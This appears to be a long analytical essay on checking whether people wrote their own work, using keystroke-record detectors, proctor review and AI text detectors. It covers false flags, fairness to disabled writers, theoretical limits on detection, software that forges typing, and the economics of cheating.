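In its original guidelines, Duolingo told proctors to look for irregular typing, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements. Between the trials, it dropped irregular typing, added the presence of an outside resource, and told proctors not to uphold a flag unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. The table shows the estimated share of fake flags that proctors upheld.

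| Test takers | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 29% |
| Western (American, Canadian and French) | 32% | 13% |
| Indian | 60% | 42% |
| Chinese | 82% | 29% |

Proctors did much better in the second trial, but they still upheld more than a quarter of the flags. The two trials used different exams and were months apart, which may also explain some of the improvement.

Each nationality group had only 15 to 30 people per trial. The improvement for Chinese test takers is too large to attribute to chance. The changes for the other two groups could be due to chance, although the paper's discussion wrongly describes the Western one as statistically significant. In the second trial, proctors were still significantly more likely to uphold a fake flag against an Indian test taker than against a Western one. Belzak and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between proctors and test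 takers may contribute, since 70% of proctors come from the Americas or Europe and only 13% from Asia. They didn't test this explanation.

Errors by the detector and the proctors can compound. Suppose the detector flags 2.79% of honest people in one group and proctors uphold 29% of those flags, while in another group the detector flags 0.23% and proctors uphold 13%. Out of 10,000 honest people in each group, proctors would wrongly uphold flags against about 81 in the first and three in the second. The detector's rates are for test takers from Eastern Asia and Northern America, while the proctors' rates are for Chinese and Western test takers. These groups don't match exactly, so the result is only a rough illustration.

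Stricter guidelines may also let more cheats through. The share of genuine flags that proctors rejected rose from 9% to 13%, and nobody knows how many of those flags were right.

The two sets of results suggest a limit on the share of genuine flags that are wrong. Proctors rejected 71% of fake flags but only 13% of genuine ones. If they reject false alarms as often as fake flags, false alarms can't make up more than about 18% of genuine flags. The first trial's figures, 50% and 9%, give the same limit. That would fit the case in which 10% of test takers copy and 82% of flags are right. But proctors may find false alarms harder to dismiss, because these fall on people whose typing resembles copying, whereas fake flags fell on people whose typing had not looked suspicious. In that case, more of the genuine flags could be wrong.

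Duolingo had good reason to stop asking proctors to look for irregular typing. The detector already bases its flag on typing, so a proctor who notices the same odd rhythm adds little new evidence. An independent check would help much more. In the example where 2% of students copy, a second check that caught 80% of copying and wrongly flagged 5% of honest writers would raise the share of accusations that are correct from 46% to 93%, if its errors were independent of the detector's. A phone visible in the video is closer to independent evidence.

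Human review also works badly if reviewers defer to the software. Dolan (2026) describes an experiment in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Experts were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh decision when they believed it came from AI instead of a colleague. The experiment was about grading, but reviewers may defer to a flag for copying in the same way, because it is also a harsh judgement from a machine.

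Rereading a flagged essay may not do much to prevent a wrong accusation. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* warns that even expert educators can't reliably recognise AI-generated text. Experience with language models may help. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a study in which five people who used them daily made one error on 300 articles, but a university can't assume its teachers have the same skill.

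### Honest writers with unusual records

Some people write in ways that look like copying. The evidence is strongest for those who draft on paper and then type up the result. In the Stony Brook collection that Mehta and colleagues used, the "plagiarized" texts were ones that people had composed earlier and then retyped. The LightGBM detector's F1 score on that collection was 86.1%. If the score was calculated with copied text as the target, as the study's other figures suggest, the detector must have flagged at least 76% of the retyped texts, the lowest share that could produce that score. An honest author typing up a notebook would be wrongly flagged at the same rate.

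There is less evidence about people who plan in their heads. The two composers whom Crossley and colleagues' detector probably flagged revised very little, perhaps because they had planned carefully, but the researchers never asked them how they had worked. Nobody seems to have recruited careful planners and measured how often a detector flags them.

*Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features in Longitudinal Student Writing* suggests that teachers would often be misled if they tried to allow for such habits by comparing an essay with the same student's earlier records, because most measures varied so much from one task to the next. A student who usually revises heavily but types one essay straight through may have already known what to say.

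Dictation can leave very few keystrokes on record. If a student dictates 2,700 characters of a 3,000-character essay and types the rest, Cursive's effort score would be 10%. A student who pasted most of an essay could get the same score. *Humanly* returns "inconclusive" when there is too little timing data to judge, which is fairer than treating the missing keystrokes as suspicious. But it also counts rapid accumulation of text and untracked sources as anomalies, so dictated passages might still attract attention. The paper mentions dictation only as a way to bring in outside text and gives no false-flag rate for people who normally dictate.

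Disabled writers face a similar problem with assistive technology. Word prediction can insert several letters at once, and an on-screen keyboard can change the timing of every key. Researchers often remove such variation from their data. Mehta and colleagues made participants in their study of reworded answers turn off autocorrect, grammar tools and browser extensions. Niu and colleagues discarded answers with non-standard key codes, which some assistive tools may produce. This makes the data cleaner, but a low false-flag rate in such a study doesn't show that the detector is safe for people who depend on these tools.

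Text detectors offer a partial comparison. *BAID* (2025) tested four of them on human-written text from students with and without disabilities. E5 correctly labelled 19% of the disabled students' texts as human, compared with 37% of the other students' texts. For ZipPy, the figures were 26% and 15%. The remaining two detectors had nearly equal rates for both groups. So a university can't assume that all detectors have the same bias or that one fairness test will cover them all.

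Banning writing aids would make the typing data easier to interpret, but it could also shut out students who need these aids. Morgan (2026) argues in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind* that many disabled students learn with the same tools that universities now treat as a threat to academic integrity.

### Voluntary and required records

*Humanly* supports writers who choose to record their work, as a novelist might in case a publisher later doubts it, and students who must do so under course rules. Writers can set the rules for their own documents and generate a certificate if they want one. For an assigned task, the teacher sets the rules, and the program shows them to students before they begin.

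The difference matters when no record exists. The table uses invented figures for 900 honest writers and 100 copyists.

| | Voluntary record | Required record |
|---|---|---|
| Honest writers without a record | 720 | 45 |
| Copyists without a record | 90 | 30 |
| Chance that a writer without a record copied | 11% | 40% |

With a voluntary system, a missing record raises the chance of copying from 10% to only 11%, because most honest writers don't have a record either. It would be unfair to hold this against them, especially if they wrote the text before anyone asked for a record. With a required system, a missing record is a better reason to ask questions, but in this example most people without one are still honest. Their software may have crashed, or they may have drafted on paper or on another computer. Many people who copied have a record, because they retyped the text in the required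 program.

A university can reasonably penalise a student who ignores a clear rule about keeping a record, but breaking that rule is a separate offence from submitting someone else's work and doesn't prove that the student did so. The rule is fair only if students know about it before they start and have another way to comply if the software doesn't suit them. *Humanly* recommends that institutions set policies for consent, access, storage, appeals and the training of people who read the certificates. It also warns against using certificates as "disciplinary shortcuts".

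A voluntary system can become required in practice. If most authors send publishers a certificate, an editor may start to distrust those who don't, even though no contract requires one. Some writers may also object to the recording itself. In *Humanly*'s user study, people who reviewed certificates rated the system's fairness and trustworthiness at 4.36 out of 5. The writers gave an average of 3.73 on a separate set of questions, which covered anxiety about recording, accountability and proof of authorship.

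Universities have reasons to want more records. Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, wants them to assess how students develop and defend their work. Goldbach cites research published in November 2026 by England's higher education regulator and Advance HE, which drew on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. It found that a significant proportion of assessments are unsupervised and that students can complete many of them to a high standard with AI and little effort. A course that collects drafts from everyone at least avoids demanding them only from students who already look suspicious.

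Recent disputes show why universities need rules about evidence. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student received an F over alleged AI use and then won an appeal. One case can't show how often such accusations are wrong, and a count of successful appeals would miss wrongly accused students who don't appeal. *Moral Lessons From the Demoralized* (Collins, 2026) criticizes John Paul Rollert's article in The Atlantic for describing professors as judges of AI cheating without examining how strong their evidence is.

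Hao opposes an outright ban on detectors but wants institutions to agree on shared rules, so that the standard of proof doesn't depend on which instructor a student has. Hao also recommends combining take-home essays with supervised writing and checking whether the two are consistent. This gives a flagged student a chance to show that they can write at the same level. A weaker supervised essay wouldn't prove copying, though, because the student had less time and may write better with tools they can't use in the exam room.

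## Whether imitation gains on verification over time

A university that buys a verification tool in 2026 may still be using it in 2030, when language models and forging software will both be better. Verification tools will probably improve too, but imitators have some advantages that toolmakers can't easily remove.

### The imitator's advantages

Human typing data are public, and nobody can withdraw them. With such data, Condrey needed only about half an hour on a consumer graphics card to train the forger that imitates sequence.

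A cheat can also practise against a check already in use. Grammarly Authorship shows writers their report before anyone else sees it, so a student could read it, change something and try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of passing, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one pass. Repeating the same forgery would work less well, because similar attempts tend to fail together, but a student who learned from each failure might do better.

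A toolmaker has to stop every kind of forgery, because an imitator needs only one that works. Even with Lotto and colleagues' best mixture of training data, a detector was weak against two of the twelve forgers, and a cheat with access to all twelve would use one of those two.

People willing to type for money will also remain available. Crossley and colleagues paid $12 to each person who completed their writing session, which lasted 40 to 50 minutes and included an argumentative essay. A student could pay a stranger a similar amount to compose an essay from scratch without AI, and only the claim about who wrote it would be false.

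### A limit on every detector

If forged records had the same distribution as human ones, no detector could tell them apart. Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far a forger is from that point. Any rule for accepting or rejecting records will accept some share of the human records and some share of the forged ones. TV is the largest gap between those two shares that any rule can achieve. It is 1 if some rule separates the two groups perfectly and 0 if their distributions are the same.

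With equal numbers of human and forged records, no detector can have an error rate below:

lowest error = ½(1 − TV)

For the sequence forgeries, Condrey measured a total variation distance (TV) of 0.275 on the coefficient of variation. The lowest possible error using that coefficient alone is ½ × (1 − 0.275), or about 36%. At a TV of 0, it would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

The same limit means that the false-flag rate and the pass rate must add up to at least 1 − TV, so a checker who allows 1% false flags has to accept the pass rates in the last column.

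| TV | Lowest error | Lowest pass rate at 1% false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 49% |
| 0.275 | 36% | 71.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 99% |

The error rates at Condrey's thresholds are consistent with this limit. At the best threshold, 0.80, the two error rates for the sequence forgeries add up to 75.3%, slightly above the minimum of 72.5%.

But the 36% limit applies to only one measure. The same forgeries differed from human typing by 1.9 standard deviations in their share of long pauses. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a detector using that measure alone could reduce its error to about 17%. The TV for a whole record is at least as large as the TV for any single measure taken from it.

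Condrey also gives retyping a TV of 0 "on any feature set", which would make it impossible to detect. This figure depends on the same assumption as Condrey's proof, and the retyping experiments contradict that assumption. The bound describes what would happen if the distance shrank, without establishing that it is shrinking.

### Small differences in a long record

A forger can be almost perfect on each keystroke and still be detectable over a whole essay. Suppose forged intervals are longer than human ones by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, far too little to notice in a single interval. If the keystrokes are independent, the random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of their number, so the difference stands out more and more:

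combined difference = 0.05 × √1,600 = 2

After 1,600 keystrokes, or about 300 words, the averages for genuine and forged typing are 2 standard deviations apart, and the checker's lowest possible error rate is about 16%. After 6,400 keystrokes, they are 4 standard deviations apart, and the lowest possible error rate is about 2%. If a forger halves the difference per keystroke, the checker can still reach the same error rate with a record four times as long.

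Keystroke intervals aren't independent. Condrey found a correlation of 0.087 between one human interval and the next. If each interval depended only on the one before it, this correlation would reduce the combined difference after 1,600 keystrokes only from 2 to about 1.8.

Differences between people are a much bigger problem. A slow typist is slow for the whole essay, and collecting more of that person's keystrokes doesn't average this out. If s is the standard deviation of people's own averages, in the same units as d, the difference per keystroke, then:

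combined difference = d ÷ √(s² + 1/n)

| Keystrokes (n) | Everyone has the same average (s = 0) | People's averages vary slightly (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| 1,600 | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| 6,400 | 4.0 | 0.50 |

Even this modest variation between people keeps the combined difference from exceeding 0.5, however long the record is. That may be why Lotto and colleagues found that extending samples beyond 70 keystrokes usually added little. A checker could compare the writer with their own earlier records, but most keystroke measures also change from one assignment to the next.

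Long records help most with features that honest writers share. The correlation between neighbouring intervals might be such a feature, since it was about 0 in Condrey's two simpler kinds of forgery. Chance could easily hide the gap between 0 and 0.087 in a record of 100 keystrokes, but with 1,600 the gap is about 3.5 times the typical random error. Whether a checker could use this gap depends on how much the correlation varies among honest writers.

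### How checkers can respond

Toolmakers can retrain their detectors on new forgeries, as Mehta and colleagues did with complete success against a forger they already had. Pangram has similarly adapted its text detector. According to *One pager brief on Pangram Labs*, a baseline version caught 73% of AI text that software had rewritten to seem human, and a version aimed at such rewriting caught 94%.

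Detectors can be retrained only after someone has collected the new forgeries, so the first people to use a method may get through. But a forger can't improve a record once it has a trusted timestamp. If a novelist forged one in 2026, a publisher who kept the file could check it again with the detectors of 2030. This should worry a novelist more than a student, whose university is unlikely to re-examine an old essay. Each recheck with a new detector would also risk falsely flagging honest authors.

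Checkers can keep their methods private and limit the number of attempts. An exam that charges for each sitting and gives no typing score is much harder to practise against than a free browser extension. But secrecy harms honest writers, because a student can't answer evidence that the university won't explain. It also doesn't stop a forger who imitates human typing as closely as possible without knowing what the detector measures.

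### Whether a stable writing process helps

Crossley and colleagues expect keystroke detectors to stay accurate longer than text detectors. They argue that language models will change but "the process of authentic writing should remain stable". This is a good argument about ordinary copying, because detecting retyping doesn't depend on which model composed the essay. A new model therefore gives no extra help to someone who retypes its text without disguising the copying.

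The fact that people will go on writing in the same way is a weaker argument about imitation, because a process that doesn't change is easier to copy, and a forger can learn it from typing recorded years ago. The Learning Agency's *How Keystrokes Could Curb ChatGPT Plagiarism*, which describes Crossley's work, calls the writing process "something AI cannot replicate" and concludes that better models will have no effect on it. But software may be able to reproduce the process even if people never change it. Software already reproduces some of the timing, and a small model trained on students' recordings could move between drafting and revising much as people do.

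Writing habits may also change. Someone who accepts suggested words or has a program rephrase a paragraph leaves a different record from the people in Crossley and colleagues' study, who wrote before ChatGPT's release. Finished prose may be changing too. In a Greek news article, Skai.gr (2026) argues that human language is converging on the language of machines and that this makes it harder to tell who wrote a text.

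### The 2023 debate about text detectors

Researchers had the same argument about finished text soon after ChatGPT appeared. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that the TV between human and AI text limits any detector's area under the curve:

area ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text were 0.2, even the best detector would have an area under the ROC curve of at most 68%. To catch 90% of AI text while wrongly flagging only 1% of human text, a detector would need a TV of at least 0.89.

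The theorem is sound, but the prediction that detection would become harder also assumed that more advanced models would write more like people. Sadasivan and colleagues called this assumption intuitive but admitted that it was very hard to test, because nobody can directly measure the total variation distance between two kinds of real text. They used simplified substitutes. In one test, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each word or part of a word with its group, and found that larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human text. However, GPT-2 dates from 2019, and five groups are too coarse to capture most of what makes prose sound like a machine.

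Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a checker often has more than one text. With a TV of 0.1, the best possible area for a single text is about 60%. The area approaches 100% as the number of independent texts from the same source grows. The number needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV quadruples it, as with keystrokes. Their example was a social media account with a long history of posts. Having many texts helps a website looking for automated accounts much more than a teacher with one essay, although a longer essay gives the detector more evidence.

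The two results are compatible. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey that presents both, adds that paraphrasing can still make detection difficult. Neither theorem could establish how the distance would change as models improved.

### Text detectors in late 2026

Text that a model writes in its usual style has become easier to detect. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors and found that one, Pangram, had false-flag and miss rates near zero. Only Pangram could keep false flags at or below 0.5% and still detect AI text well.

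The strongest recent evidence comes from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*. They gave general-purpose language models one document at a time and asked who had written it. On a large collection of essays, stories, reviews and articles, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1, from a company that employs one of the researchers, also caught 97% and flagged no human texts.

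A detector can't do that well unless the TV is at least 0.97 on those texts. Three years of progress therefore haven't brought ordinary AI prose close to human prose, contrary to what Sadasivan and colleagues expected. Progress has helped the detectors instead. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o (2024) identified the source correctly 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) 94%.

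Imitating a particular author works better. *AI detectors rarely flag human writing, but sometimes miss AI text imitating real authors* (Lee, 2026), a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, tested three detectors on 495 passages by established writers and on passages from three language models. Each model wrote some passages from a basic prompt and others in the style of an author whose work it had just been given.

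| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI, basic prompt, missed | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| AI, imitating an author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| – fiction only | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| – blogs only | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| – scientific writing only | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The results for scientific writing are worrying for universities, but those for fiction could be somewhat reassuring for publishers of novels. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss, and counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6%. The human passages all came from well-known writers and predated ChatGPT, so the low false-flag rates may not hold for students.

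Pangram has since released a new version that wrongly flags one document in 24,000 by the company's own count, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). But University of Florida (2026) describes a study by Traynor and colleagues that found commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". The University of Kentucky (2026) also warns instructors that a detector's effectiveness can change in much less than a semester, as companies release and update their models.

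Text written partly by a person and partly by AI remains the main weakness. Nature's *AI-detection tools have made huge leaps forward* (August 2026) examined the new detectors, and China's Science and Technology Daily (2026) reported some of its tests. One test used an article by Elena Vicario, director of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers. Vicario supplied the ideas and the first draft, had AI polish the wording, and then revised the text again with human editors. An older version of Pangram rated the article 100% AI, and the new version rated it 96%. Nature also found that a passage could score differently alone than within a longer article.

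Pangram explains that the percentage combines judgements about separate segments of the text and doesn't measure how much of the work AI did, so light polishing throughout can produce a very high score. Desai and colleagues faced the same difficulty in scoring their tests. They counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose, even in a set where the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram requires more editing before it applies an AI label.

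Given these results, a student who retypes a model's essay word for word is now more likely to be caught by a good text detector than by a typing detector as good as Duolingo's, which caught 41% of copied answers at a 1% false-flag rate. The comparison isn't exact, because Duolingo's answers were much shorter than most of the texts in Desai and colleagues' collection. Using both detectors would also make imitation harder. If one misses 10% of cheats, the other misses 59%, and their errors are independent, about 6% would get past both.

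Desai and colleagues also asked the models who had come up with a text's ideas. This matters for students who reword a model's answer, because the wording is then their own. When people had written stories in their own words from a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI-generated 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time. Every model's score is a multiple of 2%, so the sample probably had just 50 such stories. The test also doesn't show how well the models would do on science essays, where an honest student and a model should often make the same points.

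Models can sometimes name the human author too. Fable identified the writers of 55% of 15,136 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. This ability might help a publisher check whether a manuscript sounds like an established novelist, though a good imitation could mislead the model. It would rarely help with a student's work, since models seldom recognise anyone who has published little. It also makes anonymous writing less safe for people who publish a lot, even without a keystroke log.

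Nobody has run the same test on each year's typing forgers and detectors, so there is no comparable record for typing checks. The history of text detection gives some reason to doubt that imitation must win, but typing is easier to forge in one respect, because forging software is built only to type like a random person, while language models aren't built to write like one.

### What happened to CAPTCHAs

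For more than two decades, websites have tried to tell people from programs with CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as distorted words. *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) proposed building them from problems that AI couldn't yet solve. Either the puzzle would keep programs out, or someone would advance AI by breaking it.

Programs broke the puzzles repeatedly. Mori and Malik's program solved 92% of one kind of distorted word and 33% of a harder kind in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, published the same year. By 2013, Goodfellow and colleagues at Google reported 99.8% accuracy on the hardest category of its own text puzzles in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Google moved towards puzzles in which people pick out images. Plesner and colleagues solved all the image puzzles they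 tried in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024).

Cheats could get past CAPTCHAs without better software by paying people to solve them. Motoyama and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied services that sold solutions for as little as $1 per thousand. The CAPTCHAs worked as designed, since a person solved each one, but it wasn't the person the website meant to test. Hired copyists exploit the same weakness, because a check that a person did the work doesn't establish which person did it. Motoyama and colleagues argue that a CAPTCHA should be judged economically, by comparing the price of a solution with the value of what it protects. Even at $1 per thousand, solving CAPTCHAs is unprofitable for a scheme that earns less than that from them.

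Tools that verify writing have more evidence to examine than CAPTCHAs do. A CAPTCHA lasts a few seconds, while writing an essay produces thousands of keystrokes as well as the text itself. But a website can replace a broken puzzle overnight, whereas a toolmaker can't ask people to start writing differently. Wrong rejections also do more harm when the test is an essay. Websites can tolerate many of them because someone who fails a CAPTCHA can try another, but a university that wrongly rejected one essay in ten would seriously harm honest students.

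### One false certificate or thousands

The same economic test applies to certificates. Retyping 500 words takes about 10 minutes at 50 words a minute, the speed Condrey assumes. The table uses that speed and an invented wage of $15 an hour. The earnings are also invented, except for the novel's, which are the reported value of Falade's deal.

| What the cheat wants certified | Typing time | Cost of typing | Possible earnings |
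|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 product reviews of 100 words | 333 hours | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 1,000 essays of 500 words, for sale | 167 hours | $2,500 | $20,000 |
| One novel of 80,000 words | 27 hours | $400 | $2 million |

If the check can stop software from forging keystroke timing, a rule that a person must type every word would put the review business out of operation, even if the check never detected retyping. Without that protection, software could type 10,000 reviews for almost nothing. The rule would reduce the essay seller's profits and make no difference to the novelist.

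The chance and the cost of getting caught matter as well. Cheating pays, on average, when:

pass rate × earnings > cost + (1 − pass rate) × penalty

If a check passed only 10% of retyped novels, an attempt at a $2 million deal would still be worth $200,000 on average before costs. The penalty for failure would have to exceed about $222,000 for the attempt to lose money on average, and a publisher can't impose that just by rejecting the manuscript. The risk of losing a career might deter an established author, but someone with no reputation has less to lose.

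Mass production also gives the checker more chances to catch a forgery. If a detector has an independent 1% chance of catching each forged text, the chance that 1,000 forgeries all escape is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Catching one won't expose the other 999 unless something connects them, such as an account, a payment or similar timing. But a website can pool records from many accounts and look for such connections. Chakraborty and colleagues' argument about multiple samples works best in that setting.

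Desai and colleagues put the cost of screening 1,000 documents, averaging about 750 words each, at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1. A website can afford to screen every review it receives at either price. A publisher considering a $2 million novel can afford far more than an automated check, including a long conversation with the author about the book.
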